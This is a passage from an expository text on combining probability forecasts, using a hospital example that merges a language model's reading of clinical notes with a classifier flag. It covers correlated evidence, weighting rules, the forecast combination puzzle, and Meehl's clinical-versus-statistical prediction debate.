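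*Both inputs rely on the same faulty source.* If a sensor gives a false oxygen reading, the classifier uses it and the nurse writes it in the notes that the language model reads. The classifier and the language model then agree because both relied on the false reading. Ignoring the flag prevents double counting, but it doesn't correct the 40% estimate, which already includes the false reading.

Such a link can be hard to find. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who predict whether a company will default. In one group, the analysts separately use its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers. In the other, all three rely on the same credit-rating report. The two sets of reports may look alike, and Bara proves that no one can tell from the reports alone which situation applies. If two reports are each right 70% of the time and agree, the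 correct estimate, starting from even odds, is 70% if one is a copy and 84.5% if they are independent. Any single answer is therefore wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two situations. Knowing where the reports came from helps, but sources with no recorded link can still have a common cause, such as interference that affects two sensors.

Different wording doesn't prove that reports are independent either. Bara tested a program that removes duplicate reports from language models by grouping similar ones. Changing the wording altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources altered it by only 0.04.

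### Discounting the flag

An exponent between 0 and 1 on the likelihood ratio can represent the overlap, which is the same as multiplying the 0.62 by that exponent. For the patient at 40%, the flag then has these effects.

| Exponent | Likelihood ratio used | Estimate after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 1.86 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 48% |
| 0 (the flag adds nothing) | 1.00 | 40% |

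The hospital can estimate the exponent from past cases. Suppose it looks up patients whom the language model rated near 40% and finds that the classifier flagged 68% of those who deteriorated and 50% of those who stayed stable. Among these patients, the flag's likelihood ratio is 0.68/0.50 = 1.36, which corresponds to an exponent of one half. Agarwal and colleagues define the correct update the same way, using the likelihood ratio among cases that look alike to the reader.

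A single exponent is still an approximation. In the same invented data, the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 and takes 40% to 30%, while an exponent of one half would give 33%. The exponent can be above 1 if the classifier tends to be right about the patients the language model misjudges. Without past cases, the doctor can only say that the answer probably lies between 40% and 55%, nearer to 40% if the notes are full of vital signs.

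### What repeated reports are worth

A hospital might also have several reports of the same kind, such as three classifiers that all use one bedside monitor. Suppose that k reports are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have correlation r. If a single report has variance v, the average of all k has variance v[1+(k−1)r]/k. The average of n independent reports has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k reports are worth:

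n = k / [1+(k−1)r]

If the correlation r between reports is 0, k reports are worth k independent reports, and if r is 1, they are worth one. They are never worth more than 1/r, so a correlation of 0.5 limits them to two. For example, if two reports each average four equally informative facts and have two facts in common, r is 0.5 and the pair is worth 1.33 independent reports.

Bara shows that the formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, uses it to discount any sources with a common origin, fitting r on held-back cases. Wu claims exactness only when the sources are independent or identical.

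Bara also tested a formula that ignores the correlation. A language model read short memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. With one reading of one memo, the formula's 95% range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, it did so 93% of the time. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, and the correlation between those errors was 0.72. With Bara's estimates, the formula that accounts for correlation makes 32 readings of one memo worth about 1.2 independent readings. The hospital would therefore gain little from having its language model read the same notes repeatedly.

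For yes-or-no reports the formula is only approximate. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate the exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time. They assume that a source forms a reading, which may be wrong, and that each report passes on that reading but sometimes reverses it by mistake. They define dependence as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is, and they vary it while keeping each report's accuracy at 65%.

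At a dependence of 0.3, the source's reading is right 74.9% of the time and each report reverses it 19.9% of the time. All three reports are right if the source is right and none reverses it, or if the source is wrong and all three reverse it. This happens 38.7% of the time, and all three are wrong 13.5% of the time. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.87, the same as 1.70 independent reports.

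| Dependence | Worth by the formula | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | A 40% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 55% |

The last column assumes that all three reports are unrelated to the narrative judgement. Even a dependence of 0.3 removes almost two thirds of what the second and third reports would have added. Outweighing the senior doctor's 80% takes the equivalent of 2.24 independent reports, so three classifiers with a dependence of 0.3 cannot do it. If the three reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

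People who worry about double counting often count each source once. Shao and colleagues calculated the error this causes, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability. Keeping only the earliest report from each source was less accurate than counting every report in full when dependence was 0 or 0.3, and more accurate when it was 0.6 or 1. At 0.3 and 0.6, counting the majority of a source's three reports as one report was more accurate than either method. So if the hospital knows that three classifiers share a monitor but doesn't know how strongly their errors are linked, it can treat their majority verdict as a single 65% signal. Shao and colleagues built these cases to test language models, only some of which combined the reports almost perfectly.

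### If the 40% is wrong

Every estimate for this patient starts from the language model's 40%, and nobody has checked the model's calibration. If patients the model rates at 40% deteriorate only 20% of the time, the flag should raise the estimate to 32%, not 55%. Starting from 40% would then be an error of 0.98 in log-odds, which is larger than the flag's whole effect of 0.62, so it would matter more than the choice of exponent.

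This can be fixed by using the language model's results on past patients to correct its 40% estimate before applying the flag. If its past estimates were twice as far from the base rate as they should have been on the log-odds scale, halving that distance lowers 40% to 29%. A flag then raises the estimate to 43% at full weight, or to 36% with an exponent of one half.

The language model may also have started from the wrong base rate. If it assumed that 10% of such patients deteriorate, its reading of the notes raised the odds sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.67. Applied to the true base rate of 20%, the same sixfold increase gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Telling the model the base rate beforehand may prevent this error, but we can check whether it used the figure only by testing it on past cases.

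With enough records, the hospital can replace most of these steps with a count. Suppose the language model rated 200 past patients near 40%, and 50 of them deteriorated. The classifier flagged 34 of those 50 and 75 of the other 150, so 34 of the 109 flagged patients deteriorated. The estimate for a new patient with the same rating and a flag is therefore 31%. This count needs no assumption about independence or calibration, but its margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and the hospital would need a similar count for every level of the language model's estimate. A formula with a few weights learned from all the past patients together makes better use of limited records.

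## Rules for combining unlike predictions

The simplest way to combine two predictions is to average them. Of the patients the balanced classifier flags, 32% deteriorate, and the language model's estimate for this patient is 40%, so the average is 36%. The flag is evidence of danger, because it raises a typical patient's chance of deteriorating from 20% to 32%, yet averaging it in lowers this patient's estimate from 40% to 36%. An average lies between its inputs, so a warning lowers the estimate whenever the probability it implies is below the doctor's existing estimate.

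A doctor who mistakes the classifier's 65% accuracy for a probability would average it with the language model's estimate of 40% and get 52.5%. That is close to the 55% that Bayes' rule gives, but only by luck. If the language model's estimate had been 10%, the same mistake would give 37.5% instead of the correct 17%. If the classifier had not flagged the patient, the doctor would presumably read that as a 35% chance and average it with 40%, again getting 37.5%, when the correct answer is 26%.

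### When an average is the right answer

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs from limited information, gives an example in which averaging two forecasts is right only if both experts saw the same evidence. The experts forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin may be biased, and at the start every degree of bias is equally likely, so both begin at 1/2. Each then sees one flip land heads and moves to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3, which is the average. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4, even though the experts report the same numbers as before.

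Averaging suits forecasts that rest on the same information. If the language model read the same notes twice and gave 32% and then 40%, the difference would be noise, and 36% would be a sensible summary. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this with a system that uses language models to search the news and forecast events. On 498 questions, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140.

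The classifier's 32% is the rate among all flagged patients, whatever their notes contain. If the flag added no information beyond the notes, and the language model was well calibrated, the right estimate would be 40%, not 36%.

The same idea works on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of 40% and 32% are −0.41 and −0.77, and their average, −0.59, is again 36%. The two kinds of average differ much more when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. In another example from the thesis, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither found it. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed a probability just under 50%. Averaging their log-odds gives about 95%, because a near-zero probability counts for much more on that scale.

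The log-odds average also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose two forecasts of deterioration are 1% and 50%, and a blood test result then multiplies the odds by four. Plain averaging gives 42% if each forecast is updated first, but 58% if the forecasts are averaged first. The log-odds average gives 29% in either order.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, averaging log-odds typically does better on real data than averaging probabilities. But a single overconfident forecast, such as 1% given without good reason, can dominate the result.

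### Adding the evidence and subtracting the base rate

On the log-odds scale, the rule that gave 55% adds the two forecasts and subtracts the base rate, which both of them already include:

−0.41 − 0.77 + 1.39 = 0.21, which is 55%

The rule is exactly right for calibrated forecasts with unrelated errors.

We can write averaging and adding as versions of one formula. On the log-odds scale, the language model's estimate is 0.98 above the base rate and the flag's is 0.62 above it. With a weight *a* on the language model's evidence and a weight *b* on the flag's, the estimate is:

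log-odds = −1.39 + *a* × 0.98 + *b* × 0.62

| *a* and *b* | What the weights assume | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | The log-odds average | 36% |
| 0.67 and 0.67 | Equally informative inputs with a correlation of 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.87 and 0.87 | The log-odds average, pushed away from the base rate by a factor of 1.73 | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | Unrelated errors | 55% |

The weights in the second row come from *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), which shows that if *k* calibrated experts are equally informed and the correlation between their information is *r*, each expert's evidence should get a weight of 1/[1+(*k*−1)*r*]. By the formula for repeated reports, these weights add up to the number of independent reports that the *k* reports are worth. Lichtendahl and colleagues derived the weights on a slightly different scale, so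 42% is approximate.

Halving both pieces of evidence, as in the first row, would be right for a hospital if its language model's estimates were twice as far from the base rate as they should be and half of the flag's evidence were already in the notes. A hospital can't know whether both conditions hold without checking past cases.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing an average away from 50% to make up for the evidence that averaging loses. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. Alur and colleagues used the square root of 3, about 1.73, which they took from earlier theoretical work. For the hospital's patient this gives −0.59 × 1.73 = −1.02, or 27%. That is lower than either input, although both were warnings.

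This happens because the usual method pushes estimates away from 50%, and the patient's estimate was below 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that estimates should be pushed away from the base rate instead. In their example, it rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, although it is nearer to 50%. Pushing the hospital's average away from the 20% base rate by the same factor gives an estimate of 50%.

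Alur and colleagues lowered the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on the same 498 questions by pushing the forecasts away from 50%. They found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%, and the push undoes some of this error. But it corrects miscalibrated inputs rather than combining separate evidence.

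*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that moving an average of forecasts slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm whenever the forecasters have different amounts of information. The proof applies to one kind of average and a starting point of 50%, and the paper notes that moving the average this way does not always help.

Shared information can make the average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two analysts estimate a loan default rate. Every rate is equally likely at the start, so the first guess is 50%. One analyst sees two past loans, both of which defaulted, and says 75%. The other sees two loans, one of which defaulted, and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 67%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been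 a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Two of the three loans then defaulted, and the right answer is 60%, which is closer to 50% than the average is.

### Learning the weights from past cases

With enough past cases, a hospital can use logistic regression to estimate the weights instead of guessing them. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and a constant that make the past outcomes most probable. A low *a* corrects for a language model that overstates its evidence, a low *b* corrects for a flag that repeats information in the notes, and the constant corrects for estimates that are generally too high or too low. The regression doesn't assume that the inputs are independent, because any overlap between them affects the fitted weights.

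The past cases must be ones the classifier did not train on. A classifier usually does better on its training cases than on new ones, so a regression fitted on the training cases would give it too much weight. Lichtendahl and colleagues avoided this when they combined three statistical models to predict defaults on about a million American home loans. They split the loans into ten parts, had the models predict each part after training on the other nine, and fitted the combining formula only to those predictions.

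The records must also cover many cases. In the last section's invented records of 200 patients rated near 40%, for example, the estimated gap between a flagged and an unflagged patient is 0.75 in log-odds, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 1.43. If the flag's errors were unrelated to the language model's, the gap would be 1.24. So 200 patients are too few to show whether the flag deserves its full weight or almost none. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, the range would be 0.45 to 1.06, which rules out both extremes but is still wide.

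### The minimum-variance weight

In 1969, Bates and Granger published the standard method for choosing the weights. It applies to forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, when those forecasts are right on average.

Suppose that the stronger forecast has errors with a spread (standard deviation) of *s*, the weaker one has errors with a larger spread *t*, and the correlation between the errors is *r*. If the weaker forecast gets a weight *w* and the stronger one gets 1−*w*, the combined error has a variance of:

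(1−*w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*² + 2*w*(1−*w*)*rst*

To find the weight that makes this smallest, we set its derivative with respect to *w* to zero:

−2(1−*w*)*s*² + 2*wt*² + 2(1−2*w*)*rst* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the weaker forecast:

*w* = (*s*² − *rst*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*)

If the spreads are 1 and 1.3, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Error spread with the best weight | Error spread with equal weights |
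|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.77 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | −49% | 0.96 | 1.12 |

The weaker forecast's best weight is zero when the correlation equals *s*/*t*, here 1/1.3 or 0.77, and negative when the correlation is higher. The weaker forecast then makes much the same errors as the stronger one, only larger, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the stronger forecast's error. Few people should try this, because it works only if they know the correlation very precisely.

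A forecast with errors 30% larger than its rival's can therefore deserve more than a third of the weight or none at all.

### Why equal weights are so hard to beat

Estimated weights often do no better than equal ones, even though they use more information. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of evidence on it. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, a plain average of several methods came third for yearly series. The three best methods overall learned from the whole collection of series at once rather than from one series at a time, so learned weights can do better than equal ones when there are enough data.

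The main explanation is that a slightly wrong weight costs very little, while estimating the right one has a cost of its own. In the table, equal weights give the weaker forecast 50% where the best weight is 37%, and this raises the error spread only from 0.79 to 0.82. Against that, a weight estimated from *n* past cases is itself wrong by some amount, which raises the variance of the combined error by about 1/*n* of its smallest possible value. Comparing the two costs shows how many past cases are needed before the estimated weight does better on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the numbers are:

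- about 11 cases if the weaker forecast's errors are 30% larger
- about 82 if they are 10% larger
- about 315 if they are 5% larger

These are minimums, because they assume that neither forecast gets better or worse over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes as another reason for the puzzle, and adds that estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. The problem also grows with the number of forecasts, since two forecasts have one correlation to estimate and ten have 45. Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error. Wang and colleagues report that later comparisons supported this.

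*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that the usual tests can't detect the difference between estimated and equal weights. The forecasting models vary so much from sample to sample that the variation hides even large differences due to the weights. On this view, a finding that estimated weights are no better than equal weights often means only that the test was too small to show a gain.

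A compromise is to estimate the weights and then move them part of the way towards equality, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simple way to do this is to add imaginary past cases in which equal weights were best. With 80 imaginary cases, a fitted weight of 25% from 100 real cases becomes 36%, and one from 1,000 real cases becomes 27%. If someone has a good guess of how unequal the forecasts are, the best number of imaginary cases is the minimum in the list above.

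Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of the same kind, such as several economists' forecasts of growth. Such forecasts tend to have similar skill and use similar data, so equal weights are close to the best ones. A yes-or-no flag and a reading of clinical notes may differ much more, so there is more to gain from estimating their weights. The hospital could reasonably start its formula with equal weights on the two pieces of evidence, discounted for overlap, and adjust them as its records grow.

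### Three recent tests

Alur and colleagues compared their system's forecasts with the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet implies a probability. They looked for the two positive weights, adding up to 1, that gave the combined forecast the lowest Brier score. Apart from the ban on negative weights, this is the Bates–Granger method applied to probabilities.

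| | 76 questions | 1,610 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the system | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the system (95% range) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Brier score of the mixture | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the harder questions, the mixture beat both the system and the market, even though the system alone was clearly worse than the market. On the 76 questions, the mixture was slightly worse than the system alone. The system had already used the market price in its forecasts for these questions, so mixing the price in again could add little. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, which still beat the market. Alur and colleagues scored each question with weights fitted to the other questions, so errors in estimating the weights also hurt the mixture's score.

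Working backwards from these figures with the Bates–Granger formula gives a correlation of about 0.8 between the system's errors and the market's on both sets of questions. So the weight on the system fell from 0.87 to 0.33 mostly because the market forecast worse than the system on one set and better on the other. On the 76 questions, even the best possible weight would have improved on the system's score by less than 0.001, too little to justify estimating it.

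The ranges are also wide. Even with 1,610 questions, the system's weight could be anywhere from an eighth to almost a half. Those questions are five snapshots of each of 322 markets, so they include fewer than 1,610 independent cases.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker language models can together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, so that the models in each group had all forecast at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they took the most accurate model as the target and combined every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They learned the weights on about half the questions and tested them on the rest.

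With learned weights on the probabilities, 28.1% of the pairs matched or beat the best model in their group, compared with 6.2% with a simple average. At least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups. The mixture was at least as good as both of its members for 96% of the pairs with learned weights and 66% with the average. Mixing more than three models brought no further gain.

Learned weights clearly did better here, and the number of cases explains much of the gain. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions for each pair and only two weights to learn. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high. But Peng and colleagues report that such corrections to single models don't generally account for the gain.

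Two features of the test favour the learned weights. Some questions were parts of a larger question, and in the main test those parts could fall on both sides of the split. The 11 successes out of 16 also depend on picking the best pair after seeing the results. Someone who had to choose a pair in advance would have a chance of success closer to 28%.

Learned weights on the log-odds did much worse, with a success rate of 7.5%. This is not strong evidence against adding log-odds, because the formula that Peng and colleagues used has no term for the base rate. It can only push forecasts towards 50% or away from it, and the same fault lowered the estimate for the hospital's patient to 27%.

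In the third test, the combined ranking was less accurate than the best model's own. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models and people read the same 500-word summaries and ranked the projects by how much they expected each to raise. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the best of three investors with business-school training scored 0.45. The ranking that combined the two scored 0.67.

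The combination gave the investor and the model equal weight. If we treat it as a plain average of two rankings on the same scale, a score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and the model's. That is at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for investors and the best models. At that correlation, the investor's best weight would be about 5%, and the combined score would still be 0.74. So the test shows that equal weights can lower the score, but learned weights would not have made the combination better than the model alone. The people and the models had read the same summary, and the models made better predictions from it.

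A mixture of the two strongest models scored 0.77, but with only 30 projects this gain could easily be luck. The comparison also put the mixtures at a disadvantage, because Csaszar and colleagues picked the best model after seeing the results, while a decision-maker has to pick one beforehand. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' order changed a good deal, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of scores, although the leading models stayed near the top.

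Adding a person can improve predictions even when the person is less accurate than the models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 171 neuroscientists which of two summaries of a study gave its real results. Three Llama 2 language models, now long out of date, were slightly more accurate on the same task. The researchers combined the answers with a logistic regression that weighted each answer in proportion to its confidence. Adding a person improved all seven possible teams of models.

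Unlike the investors, the people in this test were nearly as accurate as the models, found different questions hard from the ones the models did, and were more often right when they were more confident. Yáñez and colleagues chose the models partly because they were not much better than the people, and say that a vastly superior partner would leave people little to contribute.

Different errors are not enough on their own to beat a strong forecaster. In *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), ten language models forecast 150 events from the prediction market Kalshi. The size of a model's errors correlated only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's. Averaging the best pair of models closed 40% of the gap between the best single model and the market, but no pair beat the market overall.

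Lee and colleagues also found that the best weight can change from case to case. When the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, disagreed with the market by more than 20 points and the market price was within 10 points of 50%, siding with the model would have been right 81% of the time. When they disagreed by that much and the price was below 10% or above 90%, it would have been right 20% of the time. A single weight is too low for the first group of cases and too high for the second. The hospital could likewise let the flag's weight depend on how sure the language model is by adding one more coefficient to its regression, but it would need data from still more past patients to estimate that coefficient.

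## Formula or overall judgement, and when to override

The doctor on duty could ignore the regression and combine the flag, the 40% and the base rate in her head. Psychologists call this clinical, holistic or overall judgement. She considers everything and states a conclusion without following a fixed rule. In formula combination, a rule written in advance turns the inputs into an estimate, so the same inputs always give the same result. If the hospital's formula gives the language model's evidence full weight and the flag's evidence half weight, every patient with these inputs gets an estimate of 48%, whoever is on duty.

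Whether a formula should combine the evidence is a separate question from whether the classifier is better than the doctor. A classifier may beat a doctor because it uses better data or because she combines her data badly, and a formula fixes only the second problem. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, therefore sort comparisons by how much information the two sides share. If both have the same facts, any gap in accuracy comes from how they combine them. If the person has all the formula's facts and some others, a win for the formula is still evidence that the person combined the facts badly, but a win for the person may show only that the extra facts are useful.

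In one example, an intensive-care specialist predicted better than APACHE-II, a score based on patients' physiology and chronic illnesses. But the specialist had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

### Meehl's argument

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic case for formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reconstructs the argument, which rests on five premises:

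1. The question has a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still needed a clinician.
2. The formula and the clinician have the same information, recorded in a form that a rule can use.
3. The formula relies on how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases, and future cases will resemble past ones.
4. The clinician combines the information informally, in a way that she can't fully explain.
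5. The better method is the one that does better on average over many cases.

Meehl concluded that the formula would never do worse than the clinician.

The psychologist Gordon Allport had rejected this kind of reasoning in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes lie in his own life and he will either reoffend or not. In 1952, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint about medicine. He wrote that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide either. Meehl's position was closer to Hill's. A clinician who knows more about the delinquent may be right to give a figure other than 80%, but the only way to find out whether she does is to check her figures against what happens.

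Meehl applied the same test to a clinician who says a case is different from those in the table. He would count how often she is right when she says so, and ignore her if the table does better. His book concludes that the actuary will always "have the final word".

### Head-to-head comparisons

The earliest comparison Meehl found was on parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, with one point for each favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. By Recht's account, two prison psychiatrists were no better than the count at picking out the men who would violate parole, and one was much worse. They also left some men undecided, while the count covered everyone.

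*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies, on subjects ranging from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl write that both methods had to make predictions about the same people, and clinicians could not skip the hard cases. Both methods also had to have the same information, or one had to have all of the other's information and more. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less.

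The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. A clear win meant a gap as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy, so the ties include some sizeable differences. For example, Dawes and colleagues describe a study of bankruptcy predictions in which loan officers were right 74% of the time and a statistical method 82%, a gap just small enough to count as a tie. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the clinicians' eight wins had in common, and attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. The clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference, and access to interviews made them do worse relative to the formula.

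The counts depend on the method of analysis. Under other methods, the formula did clearly better in as few as 33% of the studies and the clinicians in as many as 16%, but the formula did better much more often under every method.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, studied the same question in hiring and university admissions. They combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which an expert or committee had at least the information the formula used. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the later results. The last two columns convert this correlation into how often each method would pick the better of two applicants, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

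| What they predicted | Correlation, formula | Correlation, overall judgement | Right pick, formula | Right pick, overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

Kuncel and colleagues report that the formula improves on overall judgement by more than 50% in predicting job performance, based on the ratio of the two correlations. This means the formula picks the better applicant six percentage points more often. For an employer who hires 30% of applicants, they calculate that overall judgement can lose a quarter of what the selection process adds to the rate of good hires. A stricter correction for overfitting removed the formula's lead on two of the five outcomes,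 but did not put the experts ahead on any.

Experts predict less accurately than formulas in large part because they weigh the evidence inconsistently. An expert may stress past achievements for one applicant and the interview for the next. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements applies her usual weights every time, and Kuncel and colleagues report that such formulas consistently predict better than the experts themselves. Earlier research found that experts' departures from their usual weights have almost no relation to the outcomes, which suggests that these departures rarely reflect real insight into particular applicants.

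Experts can still notice useful information even when they combine it poorly. Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to rate biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, on nine features and to give an overall rating of severity. Dawes and colleagues recount that the overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

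### Why the formula wins almost by definition

Recht argues that Meehl's premises almost guarantee the result. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the patients with identical recorded data deteriorate, and that a forecaster gives all of them the probability *p*. Their average Brier score is:

*q*(1−*p*)² + (1−*q*)*p*² = *q*(1−*q*) + (*p*−*q*)²

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the rate in the group. Under other scoring rules the best answer may be a different number, but it still depends only on the group's rate. If only a yes or a no counts, for example, the best answer is whichever is right more often. Once everyone agrees to use coded data and average scores, the best prediction can be found by counting how often each outcome occurs in the group.

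In the hospital's invented records, 109 past patients had a rating near 40% and a flag, and 31% of them deteriorated. Forecasting 31% for all of them gives a Brier score of 0.215. If a doctor instead forecasts 20% for half of them and 42% for the rest, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, her score is 0.227. But if her reasons are good, and the two halves deteriorate at 20% and 42%, her score is 0.202 and she beats the formula.

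Recht's derivation rules this out because it assumes that patients with the same recorded data must get the same forecast. Meehl would record whatever the doctor noticed and add it to the formula, after which the counting is again unbeatable. So the result holds for information already in the records, and a person can still contribute facts that are missing from them.

The derivation also uses the true rates, which nobody knows in advance. A real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and the estimates can be poor. Recht lists missing data, too few or too many variables, and changes in the population as possible reasons, and notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried, because the main components of job performance have stayed stable and a formula can still predict well when its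 weights are somewhat wrong. A hospital is probably safer following Recht's warning, since the Catalan prison models lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy on later releases.

A patient who will be in the hospital only once may not care about averages. Recht writes that, for people affected by a decision, its impact on the individual matters more than its average impact. This is a good reason to ask whether the score measures what matters to the patient, but not to expect the doctor's estimate to be better than the formula's, because the only evidence for trusting her with this patient is also her record with other patients. The formula's average accuracy also doesn't establish that this patient is similar to the past cases, or that the decision depends only on whether they will deteriorate.

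### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of a case unlike the past cases. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the 90% and expect him to stay at home.

*Paul Meehl*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the broken leg justifies an override because it is an objective fact, we can establish it with near certainty, and it is closely related to staying at home. Lowering the probability that Glotz goes out from 90% to 5% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171, so broken legs must be 171 times as common on the Fridays when people like him stay in as on the Fridays when they go out. Very few facts about a patient provide evidence that strong.

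For the hospital, we can turn this into three conditions for a sound override.

- *The fact is outside the model.* Neither the classifier nor the narrative judgement may already include it, or the doctor will count it twice. The family's worry fails this test because the language model read the family's account before giving its 40%.
- *It is strong enough to change the decision.* Suppose the formula gives a patient 15% and the hospital keeps anyone above 50%. The new fact then needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5.7. A fact with a ratio of 2 only raises the estimate to 26%.
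- *Someone else can check it.* A pump log that shows a tenfold overdose of a sedative an hour ago is checkable. A feeling that the patient "isn't right" is not, although it may be worth recording.

If an input is wrong, such as a false oxygen reading, the doctor should correct it and run the formula again, because the formula's other evidence is still good.

### Why people find too many broken legs

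Almost every case has something unusual about it. If there are 100 unrelated oddities that each affect one patient in 100, then 63% of patients have at least one. A doctor who looks for a reason to treat a patient as an exception will usually find one.

Some cases that the formula favours have the same kinds of oddity. Robyn Dawes tested this on the University of Oregon committee that admitted psychology graduate students. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed a screening formula, but he secretly added applicants it had rejected who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of the added applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one.

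Overriding a formula's yes-or-no verdicts improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If a formula is right 65% of the time and a doctor chooses which verdicts to reverse no better than at random, she will be right in only 35% of the cases she reverses. Doing this for one patient in five lowers overall accuracy from 65% to 59%.

Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and told them that 70% of the time it was the one whose team finished higher. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups got fewer answers right than they would have by following the rule every time. The experts may well have remembered some of the winners, which would have been a good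 reason to override the rule in those cases, but overall they still lost more correct answers by overriding than they gained.

### Making the judgement an input

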